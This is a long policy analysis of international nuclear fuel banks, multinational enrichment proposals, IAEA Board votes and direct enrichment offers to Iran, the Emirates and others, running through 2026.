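### Users keep the right to enrich

A state can draw on the bank in Kazakhstan without renouncing enrichment, and its eligibility does not depend on whether it has an enrichment plant or plans to build one. It must promise not to enrich the bank's LEU further without the IAEA's agreement, but the promise does not cover other uranium. Brazil or Japan could qualify while running a national enrichment plant.

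The safeguards rules are much stricter, and the IAEA appears to have tightened them while drafting. A 2009 proposal for the bank would have opened it to nuclear-armed states and to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). The final rules require a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which countries such as India do not have.

These tests exclude some of the governments with the most reason to fear a cut-off. If suppliers boycott a state because they suspect it of seeking a weapon, that state will usually have an open safeguards question before the Board, as Iran has had. Excluding such states is sensible, since the bank should not supply a weapons programme, but it means the bank mainly serves countries whose nuclear activities worry few people.

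### No withdrawals so far

The Ulba plant told the Kazakh news agency Kazinform that nobody had requested material since the bank opened. The statement dates from 21 August, in 2020 or a later year, and was repeated in the Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) describes an IAEA safety review in September 2025 and mentions no release of material. No request had become public by late 2026.

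Even while the bank is unused, the IAEA must have its cylinders recertified at set intervals so that they remain legal to transport. Hosting the bank may have given Kazakhstan a reputation as a safe place for other countries' uranium. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported in June 2026 that people had mentioned the country as a possible custodian of Iran's stock.

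### The American and British schemes

The United States and Britain run their own fuel assurances. According to a National Academies report, the United States announced a reserve in September 2005 and planned to make it by diluting 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That yields a few hundred tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, more than the other two reserves combined. The reserve is now called the American Assured Fuel Supply. Khlopkov writes that the 2005 proposal, unlike the Russian schemes, restricted participants' right to develop enrichment. The United States controls this stock, so a country that fears an American embargo would gain little from it.

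Britain's scheme guarantees the supply of enrichment services and holds no stock. The government promises in advance not to stop exports for political reasons. The IAEA has approved the scheme. However, Britain's enrichment plant belongs to URENCO, whose exports also need the agreement of the Dutch and German governments, so the British promise has limited value unless they support it.

Germany proposed going further by building a new enrichment plant on land that the IAEA would administer, but the plan remained a proposal. Both Russian schemes avoided the expense of building a plant by using an existing one, and the Russian government had spent only about $1 million on new facilities by the end of 2010.

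### Does an unused reserve work?

Supporters can argue that a fuel bank can succeed without being used. A supplier gains nothing from cutting off a customer who can get fuel elsewhere, so the reserve discourages cutoffs. Even if no supplier would have tried one, the reserve might reassure buyers enough that they see no need for their own plant. In a November 2009 diplomatic cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the United States said that fuel assurances should remove an incentive for national enrichment.

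The other explanation is that hardly any country needs a reserve. Buyers can choose between several enrichment companies, and worried utilities can stockpile fuel themselves. A comment quoted in World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* when the Russian store opened combined the two views. According to the comment, a complete denial of supply was very unlikely and the reserve would probably not be used, but it might comfort countries with no local source of fuel.

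The absence of withdrawals cannot decide between these explanations, because both predict it. The rules make withdrawals rarer still, since a country may apply to the bank in Kazakhstan only after every other source has failed. Other observations would be more informative:

- Records or testimony might show that a supplier considered a cut-off and dropped the idea because the customer could turn to a reserve. This would be strong evidence of deterrence, but no such case is public.
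- An eligible country might lose its supplier suddenly. If it then had to apply to the bank, the need would be real, and if it found a new supplier within months, the need would look small.
- Buyers who trusted the reserves would probably hold smaller stocks of their own and accept dependence on one supplier more readily.
- A government might cite one of the reserves as a reason for not building an enrichment plant.

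Ukraine comes closest to the case of a lost supplier. It gave up its main source of nuclear fuel during a war and replaced it with commercial contracts, although it had 15 reactors and no enrichment plant of its own. This suggests the market can handle even a severe break in supply. The test is imperfect because Ukraine ended the trade itself and had Western governments on its side. A country with less foreign support might do worse if its supplier cut it off without warning.

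Fuel stockpiling also suggests weak demand for the reserves. Reuters (2024) reported from an industry survey that several European countries that used Russian fuel bought extra supplies of it in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The bank in Kazakhstan was fully stocked by then, but these countries still preferred to store fuel themselves. They may have had a good technical reason, since a stock of finished assemblies also protects against disruptions to fuel fabrication, while the bank's uranium hexafluoride would still have to be made into fuel.

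Suppliers have continued to use uranium exports as a political tool. In November 2024 Russia restricted shipments of enriched uranium to the United States in response to an American ban on imports, according to a news log kept by the WISE Uranium Project. The reserves did not prevent this, but this one case does not prove that they fail to deter. The IAEA did not intend its bank for customers like the United States, which has nuclear weapons and its own reserve.

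On balance, lack of need explains the record better than deterrence does. Political cut-offs of reactor fuel were rare before 2010, so their absence since then is weak evidence of deterrence. The bank is also too small to discourage a supplier from pressuring a country with many reactors. The insurance argument is more plausible for a country with one or two reactors, and $150 million is a modest price for a bank meant to last until 2036. But such a country could also buy a few years' fuel in advance and store it at home, where it could use the fuel without the IAEA Director General's approval.

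### Did any country drop an enrichment plan?

There is no documented case of a country giving up an enrichment plan because of the Angarsk centre or either reserve. Ukraine and Kazakhstan are the nearest candidates.

Ukraine was considering enriching uranium itself in January 2007, according to Loukianova, and signed a memorandum on joining Angarsk that June. It never built an enrichment plant. But it had told the IAEA that it would not give up the right to enrich, and one of its aims was to depend less on Russia, which a share in a Russian company could hardly achieve. Cost might have stopped the project even without Angarsk.

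Kazakhstan's case is somewhat stronger. Observers at first doubted that such a large uranium producer would forgo enrichment, but Loukianova reports that it committed to do so. It then obtained enrichment through its ventures with Russia, mainly the separate company whose shares it sold in 2020. Access to Russian plants may have made a national plant unnecessary. That would be a success for shared ownership, though more for an ordinary commercial partnership than for the international centre. Nobody has shown, however, that Kazakhstan had a firm plan to build its own plant.

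Four countries that stayed out have not built enrichment plants either. Uzbekistan refused to join, and Jordan, Mongolia and Vietnam discussed membership but were not on Rosatom's 2015 list of members. Armenia, with one small reactor, had no economic reason to build a plant whether it joined or not. Iran wanted its own enrichment and continued its programme despite repeated Russian invitations to take part at Angarsk.

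## What governments said and how they voted

Only three governments joined Russia in the Angarsk centre, but dozens took a public position on shared enrichment and fuel guarantees. Their speeches and votes show the reasons they were willing to give for refusing. Much of the argument was about the renunciation condition, the rule that a country must give up national enrichment to qualify for assured supply.

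### Two rounds of proposals

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The oil crisis had also led governments to expect that nuclear power would spread rapidly, along with reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Several international studies followed, and the IAEA expert group of 2005 reviewed them.

An IAEA study of regional fuel centres (1975–77) found the idea technically sound but foresaw problems with technology transfer, physical security and obstruction by the host country. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80) concluded that no type of fuel cycle was inherently safer from weapons use than the others. A group on plutonium storage (1978–82) could not reach a consensus, and neither could the IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply (1980–87). A United Nations conference in 1987 took seven years to prepare and produced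 no specific conclusions.

Most of these studies concluded that sharing was feasible and would be economical at the demand then forecast. The expert group thought the talks failed mainly because governments could not agree on what non-proliferation commitments a country should make to take part. Reactor orders also slowed in much of the developed world, and the fear of widespread plutonium use faded.

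Interest revived in 2003, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed putting all enrichment and reprocessing under multinational control. Under his later three-step plan, governments would first guarantee the supply of reactor fuel, then allow new enrichment and reprocessing plants only under multilateral control, and finally convert existing national plants to multilateral control.

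Governments, companies and international bodies responded with about a dozen plans, most of them between 2005 and 2007. Yudin's 2011 list includes seven plans for fuel guarantees or reserves, three for multinational enrichment centres and three global schemes. Austria's plan was the most ambitious, because the IAEA would eventually have brokered every transaction in the fuel cycle. Nearly all the plans came from countries that sold nuclear fuel or might do so. The main exception was a proposal by the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, for an enrichment consortium that could be based in a neutral country outside the Middle East.

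By 2011 four plans were going ahead: the Angarsk centre, the Russian reserve, the IAEA bank and the British supply guarantee. None of them required a country to close a national plant or share control of it.

### What the expert group advised

ElBaradei appointed the expert group in June 2004, under Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. He asked it to identify the options for sharing, explain what would encourage countries to take part or deter them, and review past experience. He also told the members that a new approach had to do more than deny countries technology. The members served as individuals, and they did not all agree that multilateral arrangements were desirable or feasible.

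The group suggested five approaches, which governments could introduce gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government-backed arrangements among suppliers.
2. Set up international supply guarantees involving the IAEA, for example with the agency running a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to convert existing national plants to multilateral ones voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, especially regional ones.
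5. If nuclear power expanded greatly, develop stronger multilateral arrangements by region or continent.

The group listed the approaches in order of introduction and gave no agreed assessment of each one's value. Governments have so far acted mainly on the first two.

The group noted that no law obliged countries to join a multilateral arrangement, and it thought governments were unlikely to agree on such a law soon. It therefore considered voluntary participation more promising. But a country that chose to accept guaranteed supply would still have to give up building and operating enrichment or reprocessing plants, at least for the length of the contract. It would also have to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Many governments would not agree to give up enrichment even temporarily and by choice.

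### How the renunciation condition disappeared

President George W. Bush had already made the condition controversial. In February 2004 he proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their export rules, to refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without a full-scale working plant. A country that turned down the fuel offer would still have faced the export ban. Countries without plants objected, as did members of the Suppliers Group, and Washington dropped the idea.

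Other sponsors then put similar conditions in their own plans, and most of them retreated too.

| Plan | Original condition | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bush proposal, 2004 | Renounce enrichment and reprocessing | The United States dropped the plan |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (US), 2006 | "Reactor states" refrain from both | The United States removed the condition in 2007 |
| World Nuclear Association guarantee, 2006 | Forgo developing, building or operating enrichment plants | The association removed it by 2009 |
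| Six-country guarantee, 2006 | Choose the international market and do not pursue sensitive activities | The condition remained, but the plan was not among the four going ahead in 2011 |
| Angarsk centre, 2007 | Have no national enrichment | Negotiators removed it before signing |

In a 2010 study, Yudin found that the six-country plan, proposed by the main enriching states, was the only proposal at the time that still explicitly included the requirement. ElBaradei had by then concluded that any mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency will never get off the ground".

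The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) gives the best account of why a sponsor changed its mind. In 2006 the association's working group had considered renunciation a necessary condition for stronger guarantees. It then talked to countries that had no nuclear power stations but were considering them, and found that the condition would be "a major barrier" for them. They saw it as an attempt by a few technology holders to keep a monopoly. The condition made them feel less secure about supply and gave them a reason to plan their own fuel plants, in case the existing suppliers later abused their position.

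The association does not name these countries or say how many there were. Even so, the finding is fairly credible because it went against the interests of the association's members, including the large enrichment companies, which would have benefited from a rule that kept out new competitors. An appendix to the 2011 edition still includes the old condition, apparently left over from 2006.

Some supporters of fuel guarantees thought critics had misunderstood the condition. Goldschmidt, another former head of IAEA safeguards, wrote in *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* (2010) that nobody had suggested members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty should forgo their right to develop a national fuel cycle. On this account, suppliers had only offered extra guarantees to countries that chose not to use the right. The legal distinction between giving up a right and choosing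 not to use it is real, and it fits the six-country plan reasonably well. It does not fit the World Nuclear Association's plan, which by the association's own description required customers to "forgo" their rights. The distinction may also have meant little to a government whose fuel supply would depend on never using the right.

Sponsors made their plans easier to accept by removing the condition, but that condition was the only clause that would have limited the number of enrichment plants.

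### The votes in Vienna

Opposition continued after most sponsors had dropped the condition. In June 2009 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors discussed the IAEA bank, the Russian reserve and a German plan for an enrichment plant under IAEA supervision. The Group of 77 (G-77), a bloc of developing countries, refused to endorse any of them, and ElBaradei did not get permission to develop the two fuel banks further.

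Russia brought its reserve proposal back to the Board in November. The US State Department's *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009), a cable to American embassies, asked diplomats to win Board members' support for the proposal. The Board had made decisions by consensus for most of its history, but Russia requested a vote, according to a diplomat cited in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009) and Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* give the tallies for this vote and the one on the IAEA bank. Yudin lists how each country voted.

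| | Russian reserve, 27 November 2009 | IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8 (Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela) | 0 |
| Abstained | 3 (India, Kenya, Turkey) | 6 (Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela) |
| Did not vote | Azerbaijan | Pakistan |

The apparent collapse in opposition within a year was partly due to turnover on the Board. Three opponents, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, were no longer members in December 2010. Of the five opponents still on the Board, four abstained and Pakistan took no part in the vote. India and Kenya moved from abstaining to voting in favour.

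Under the second plan, countries' rights to set up or expand their own fuel production "shall remain intact", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*. The Russian plan had included much the same assurance, so this wording probably did not change many votes. Ownership may have mattered more, since the IAEA would own the uranium in its bank, while Russia would own its reserve. In March 2011 the Board approved the British supply guarantee with eight abstentions, including Peru and Singapore, which had voted for the IAEA bank three months earlier.

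In 2009 the Board passed a resolution against Iran on the same day that it voted on the Russian fuel reserve. The reserve drew more opposition than the resolution, and its opponents were not simply taking Iran's side. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that only Cuba, Malaysia and Venezuela voted against the resolution. Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa abstained on it but voted against the reserve. Argentina supported the resolution and opposed the reserve.

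The Board's approvals also overstate support among the IAEA's members as a whole, because the agency's statute reserves seats on the Board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Yudin warned that forcing votes through over developing countries' objections could confirm those countries' suspicions.

### What the objectors said

The G-77's statement of June 2009 gave political and practical reasons for its concerns. Politically, the group rejected any attempt to use a peaceful technology's "alleged 'sensitivity'" as a reason to discourage it. It also wanted the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a seat, to decide by consensus, which would have let a few determined opponents block any plan. Argentina's ambassador repeated the concerns on the group's behalf in November (G-77, 2009).

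Several of the practical objections were sound. The group pointed out that the banks would supply neither finished fuel assemblies nor natural uranium, which some reactors use. A supplier could describe a political cut-off as a commercial dispute and then try to block help from the IAEA. Goldschmidt supported the Russian reserve but noted that the IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts, so arbitrators might have to decide why a delivery had stopped, which could take months or years.

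The group also objected to excluding a country while the Board was reviewing a special safeguards report on it, because the report might rest only on allegations. The fuel banks still kept a version of this rule.

South Africa's ambassador, Leslie Gumbi, summarised the views of countries without fuel industries at a seminar in March 2009. Gumbi said that no plan should "even hint at the possibility" of these countries giving up domestic fuel production, and quoted a question about the suppliers' motives: if selling nuclear fuel is profitable, why should a few countries keep the business, and if it isn't, why are they so keen to keep it?

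The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, took a similar position at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2010 Review Conference. Egypt's foreign minister objected that a fuel bank would "codify the negative practices of the Nuclear Suppliers Group". Iran's IAEA ambassador had gone further, speaking of "nuclear apartheid". Some governments resisted a draft that encouraged efforts to develop the proposals, and the conference's final document only called for more discussion of multilateral approaches, "without affecting rights under the Treaty".

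### Five explanations

The record suggests five reasons why governments refuse shared arrangements or show little interest in them. A government may have several of these reasons at once.

- Defence of a legal right: the government will not weaken its claim to enrich under Article IV of the treaty, whether or not it plans to use it.
- Distrust of suppliers: it does not believe that foreign governments would honour a guarantee in a crisis.
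- A market that already works: it can buy fuel easily and sees little to gain from a new scheme.
- Resentment of a two-tier system: it objects to rules that let some countries keep plants and discourage others from building them.
- The wish to keep latency: it wants to remain able to make a weapon later.

The history of the renunciation condition is the best evidence that governments were defending a legal right to enrich uranium. Australia and Canada had no enrichment plants and little reason to fear a fuel cut-off, yet both made clear in IAEA talks that they would not give up the right. Governments also had grounds to think the right was part of the original bargain. In November 1967, while the treaty was still under negotiation, Switzerland said that the ban on weapons did not cover civil enrichment.

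But this motive alone cannot explain the eight votes against the Russian reserve, which left the right to enrich untouched. The G-77 feared that such schemes were really meant to discourage national enrichment, and a guarantee could become the first step towards a rule against it. This fear was about the sponsors' intentions, so it rested on distrust or resentment as much as on law.

Distrust of suppliers has some historical basis. Goldschmidt recalls that a cartel sold uranium in the mid-1970s, and that the only supplier of enrichment to Western countries at one point refused new orders or imposed very restrictive terms. Iran's dispute over Eurodif is another example. But Goldschmidt knows of no country with comprehensive safeguards that ever had to shut down a power reactor because a supplier denied it fuel, and the World Nuclear Association found that no supply disruption had ever led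 to a loss of electricity generation. When the UN Security Council sanctioned Iran's enrichment programme in December 2006, it exempted finished fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type. Goldschmidt considers this exemption the most convincing evidence that politics will not interrupt fuel supplies, though Russia, which was building Iran's reactor, could have vetoed a resolution without it.

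A share in a foreign plant is a poor remedy if distrust is the main problem. Goldschmidt compares joining a multinational plant to marriage, because leaving is slow and expensive and the shareholder depends almost entirely on one supplier. The shareholder also still needs an export licence from the host government. Goldschmidt proposes instead that supplier governments issue long-term licences in advance, valid as long as the customer meets fixed conditions. One condition is the Additional Protocol, which Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Venezuela had either not signed or not brought into force when Yudin wrote in 2011. Pakistan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have failed another condition, a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The proposal would therefore have excluded at least five of the eight countries that voted against the Russian reserve.

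The working fuel market explains why so few countries showed interest in the schemes. Yudin points out that a country must be in good standing with the IAEA to use a fuel bank, and that such a country can almost always buy fuel anyway. Gumbi, while listing other governments' objections, also described the market as successful and free of problems. But satisfaction with the market does not explain why eight governments voted against the Russian reserve, since a country with no use for a fuel bank could simply ignore one that others were paying for. Nor does it explain why a country would build a small, expensive plant of its own.

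Resentment of a two-tier system fits the votes better. The suppliers designed almost all the plans, largely without consulting the countries meant to use them. Yudin found that no country with enrichment technology was willing to seriously discuss converting its own plants. Even Japan, which supported multilateral cooperation and voted for both fuel banks, was cautious about placing national plants under international control. A government that objected to unequal rules would have had good reason to oppose such plans even if it never intended to enrich uranium.

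But some of the objectors were already in the upper tier, since Pakistan and Brazil had enrichment plants, and Goldschmidt includes Argentina as well. The G-77 also rejected the German plan, which offered a share in a plant that no single supplier would control. This somewhat weakens the argument that resentment drove the objections, but does not refute it, because the German plan would still have kept the technology from shareholders and left existing national plants alone.

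### Why speeches reveal little about latency

Brazil best supports the idea that some governments refuse in order to keep latency. Its navy helped start the centrifuge programme in the early 1980s and was still involved in running the Resende plant when Goldschmidt wrote in 2010. Inspectors had no access to the inside of the cascades at an earlier experimental site, and Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol. Brazil expected Resende to meet the needs of its two reactors by 2015, but the plant still cannot fuel one large reactor, so its economic value is modest.

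Other motives could explain the same facts. Brazil wants nuclear-powered submarines, which need enriched fuel, and it may have kept inspectors away from its centrifuges to protect the design. Latency is an unlikely motive for most of the other opponents. Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela had no enrichment plants on Yudin's list, and South Africa had dismantled its own. The Russian reserve would not have reduced any country's latency either, so a government that wanted to keep the option of a bomb did not need to vote against it.

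Official statements can do little to settle the question, because no government would admit to this motive. An admission would invite sanctions and cast doubt on the government's promise under the treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, so silence about latency is no evidence that a government doesn't want it. A government that secretly wanted the option would cite Article IV, unreliable suppliers and unequal treatment, but so would one that sincerely cared about those things, so these arguments barely help show which kind of government is making them. Yudin also complains that opponents of multilateral schemes often leave their motives and preferred alternatives unclear.

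Votes for a scheme are almost as uninformative. Japan and Germany could support fuel banks for other countries while their own enrichment plants kept running.

Yudin thinks a government that wants the option of building a bomb would not give up its enrichment programme for a multilateral scheme, though its refusal might help expose its intentions. The refusal would be the strongest evidence of those intentions if the scheme also met the government's other complaints, by offering secure fuel on equal terms and a real share in running a plant. None of the plans before the Board did all of this. A direct offer to one country can come closer, because the two sides can bargain over fuel, reactors, money and legal wording together, and a government that refuses gives up something it wants.

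## Direct offers to Iran, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Since 2005 Iran has turned down a series of arrangements under which other countries would enrich uranium for it. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and then built four power reactors. Saudi Arabia rejected those terms and in July 2026 signed an agreement with the United States that does not rule out enrichment. South Korea buys all its enriched uranium abroad, but in November 2025 it won American support for a process meant to lead to enrichment at home.

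### Iran's first offers, 2005 to 2010

In 2005 Iran had a partly built centrifuge plant at Natanz, which it had agreed not to run while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Russia, which was building Iran's first power reactor at Bushehr, proposed that Iran keep its plant at Isfahan, which turns uranium concentrate into hexafluoride gas, and ship the gas to Russia, where a joint company would enrich it. Iran would own part of the company but would do no enrichment at home and have no access to Russia's centrifuge technology.

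President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had made almost the reverse proposal at the United Nations that September, inviting foreign governments and companies to become partners in an enrichment plant inside Iran. Both sides were offering a joint venture but disagreed about which country it should be in. In February 2006 Iranian officials announced a basic agreement on the Russian plan but insisted on continuing centrifuge research in Iran. In March the foreign ministry said the plan was off the agenda, and in April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

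The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany made a fuller offer that June. Iran could become a partner in an international enrichment plant in Russia. The six governments would also support new reactors and help set up an IAEA-supervised reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran alone. Five years' fuel for one reactor the size of Bushehr is about 100 tonnes, more than the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan now holds for the whole world. The offer required Iran to suspend enrichment first, and Iran refused.

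The next offer concerned the much smaller Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to just under 20%. In 2009 it was running short of fuel, and in October the IAEA drafted a swap. Iran would send Russia about 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, roughly three-quarters of its stock, in a single shipment. Russia would enrich it further, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would get the fuel about a year later. During that year Iran would have had too little enriched uranium left to make a bomb.

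Iranian politicians of several factions objected to handing over most of the stock first and then waiting for the fuel, particularly from France, with which Iran had had a dispute over Eurodif. The government asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. That would have protected Iran against a broken promise, but it would have kept the uranium in the country until the fuel was ready, which defeated the purpose of the deal for the United States.

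In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself. Three months later Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to sign a version of the swap in which Turkey would hold the 1,200 kg and return it if the fuel did not arrive within a year. By then Iran's stock had grown so much that Iran would have kept about as much as it gave up, and the agreement did not require it to stop enriching to 20%. The United States rejected the arrangement, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

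Iran later shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear agreement and received natural uranium in return. The agreement let Iran keep a limited number of centrifuges running at home, with enrichment capped at 3.67%. Iran's willingness to send uranium abroad therefore seems to depend on whether it can keep its centrifuges.

### The consortium of 2025

American and Iranian negotiators began new talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator, and that spring they discussed a regional consortium. Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would own an enrichment plant jointly with Iran and share its output. This would have let Iran's neighbours observe its programme. It might also have let the American and Iranian governments both claim success, since Iran would still have been a partner in enrichment.

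The disagreement was again about where to build the plant. According to press reports, American envoy Steve Witkoff's proposal at the end of May would have let Iran enrich to a low level for an interim period while the members set up a joint plant outside the country. A senior Iranian official said that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering but that one outside would certainly fail. American messages on enrichment before the June strikes were mixed, according to the Arms Control Association, and President Trump wrote in early June that the United States would not allow any enrichment. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the proposal on 4 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks.

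It is hard to see how the two sides could have compromised on location. A plant in Iran would face Nephew and Clawson's objection that it could be seized, and a plant abroad would offer Iran little more than Eurodif did. A black-box arrangement would not help either, because it works by keeping centrifuge designs from a host that has none, and Iran has made its own centrifuges for decades.

### The talks of 2026

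American strikes in June 2025 had wrecked much of Iran's enrichment programme by the time the two sides met in Geneva in February 2026. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that the United States demanded that Iran dismantle its sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its remaining enriched uranium and accept limits with no end date. Iran offered to pause enrichment for some years or lower the level to 1.5%. An Iranian official quoted by Shafaq News called enrichment a sovereign right and ruled out both permanent "zero enrichment" and sending uranium abroad.

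The 1.5% offer was a real concession on material. By the separative-work formula, uranium enriched to 1.5% has had just over a third of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, compared with 63% at 3.5%. But Iran would have kept centrifuges that could do the remaining work.

The proposal Iran brought on 26 February was looser. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, reconstructed it from the accounts of officials who knew its contents. After a pause of several years, Iran would enrich uranium up to 20% for research reactors, some not yet built, using up to 30 cascades of its IR-6 centrifuges. It would keep no stock of enriched gas and would accept broad IAEA oversight. Iran also offered to dilute its existing 60% uranium. Assuming about 170 machines in a cascade and 5 SWU a year from each, 30 cascades would deliver roughly 25,000 SWU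 a year, enough for four to five significant quantities from natural uranium. Davenport thought the plan too permissive to effectively block a path to a weapon, but considered it an opening bid.

Witkoff responded by offering free fuel for the research reactors if Iran gave up enrichment. He said the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that they really wanted only to enrich. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the meeting.

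Witkoff infers that a government that refuses free fuel must want something other than fuel, which is the simplest form of the latency explanation. Davenport disputes this for several reasons. Iran had refused zero enrichment in every earlier negotiation, citing sovereignty. The United States had left the 2015 agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and had joined in bombing Iran in June 2025 while talks were under way. American fuel would also have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Witkoff apparently had no plan for that. These are good reasons to discount the February refusal, because refusing an offer reveals little about what a government wants if it has no reason to believe the offer. They apply less well to 2006, when the proposed host was Russia, the package included a dedicated fuel reserve, and the United States had not yet abandoned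 an agreement with Iran.

Iran's stock of fuel for the Tehran reactor is also ambiguous evidence. Witkoff considered a supply of seven to eight years suspicious. Davenport suggests that past difficulty in buying fuel may explain it, and notes that finished fuel assemblies are harder to misuse than uranium in gas form. A customer that expects to be cut off would stockpile fuel whether or not it also wanted the option of building a bomb.

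After a ceasefire in April, the two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June. The text, published in Axios' *READ* (2026), commits them to agree on how to deal with the enriched stockpile, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision, and to discuss enrichment later. Washington thus accepted that Iran might dilute the material at home, but the memorandum did not settle who would enrich uranium in future, or where. The Carnegie Endowment criticised it as too vague, arguing that precise agreements have worked better with Iran, even when they were more permissive than outsiders would like.

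*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes two remaining disputes. Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, but Iran wanted a shorter suspension. Trump also still seemed to want the diluted uranium shipped out, while Iran wanted to keep it. Some people had mentioned Kazakhstan as a possible custodian, but it could not simply add the material to the IAEA fuel bank on its soil because the bank is already full.

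The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 strikes, and it has not been able to check how much survived. That amount contains about ten significant quantities of uranium-235. By the formula, it has already had about 98% of the enrichment work needed for weapons material, so a small hidden cascade could do the rest.

Iran's statements about sending this material abroad have been inconsistent:

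- In early June an Iranian news agency denied that Iran had agreed to a transfer, and said the subject was not under discussion (Xinhua's *Iran dismisses uranium transfer claim* (2026)).
- In late September unnamed sources said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party, as reported by Harisi (2026), in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*.
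- On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Russia so (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)).

Rezaei's statement carries the most weight because it is on the record, more recent and from the supreme leader's representative on the council. It could still be a bargaining position, since Iran shipped enriched uranium to Russia in 2015.

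The American position is no clearer. In October Vice President JD Vance called for meaningful cuts in Iran's enrichment capacity. According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), it was unclear whether Vance was retreating from the demand for zero enrichment or describing first steps towards ending the war. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). By 4 December the two governments had no direct talks planned. Ravid's *Scoop* (2026) reported that Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before any meeting, and that the United States refused to make concessions to get one.

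| Offer | Where enrichment would take place | What Iran would receive | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2005–06 | Russia | A share in a joint company | Agreed in principle, but would not stop research at home |
| Six governments, June 2006 | Russia | Partnership, a five-year fuel reserve, help with reactors | Refused to suspend enrichment first |
| Fuel swap, October 2009 | Russia, for this fuel only | Fuel for the Tehran reactor | Asked for a simultaneous exchange in Iran |
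| Consortium, May 2025 | Outside Iran, after an interim period | A share in a regional plant | Rejected |
| United States, February 2026 | Outside Iran | Free fuel for research reactors | Rejected |
| Memorandum, June 2026 | Left to later talks | An end to sanctions under a final deal | Signed, with no final deal by December |

### What the Emirates gave up

The Emirates announced in an April 2008 policy paper that they would seek nuclear power without enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. They had no reactor, no centrifuges and no staff who had worked with either. Their reputation needed repair because A. Q. Khan's network had shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai, and some members of the US Congress worried about goods passing through Emirati ports to Iran.

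A 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States made this policy legally binding. American law requires such an agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies may export reactors or nuclear fuel, but it does not require the other country to renounce enrichment. In the 2009 agreement, the Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess on their territory or possess plants there for either activity, and they accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials began to call these terms the "gold standard".

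In return the Emirates gained access to American nuclear technology. In December 2009 they chose a South Korean consortium to build four large reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. They still needed American cooperation because the Korean design contained American technology and parts that required American export approval. The plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirati operator got most of the security that a fuel bank is meant to provide from commercial contracts, without relying on any international guarantee. In 2012 it signed contracts with six companies for different stages of the fuel supply, including URENCO and enrichers in Russia and France.

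The Emirates also protected themselves against being the only country to make this sacrifice. Under an agreed minute attached to the treaty, American terms for the Emirates must be no less favourable than those for any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can request consultations with the United States about amending the treaty, but an amendment is not guaranteed.

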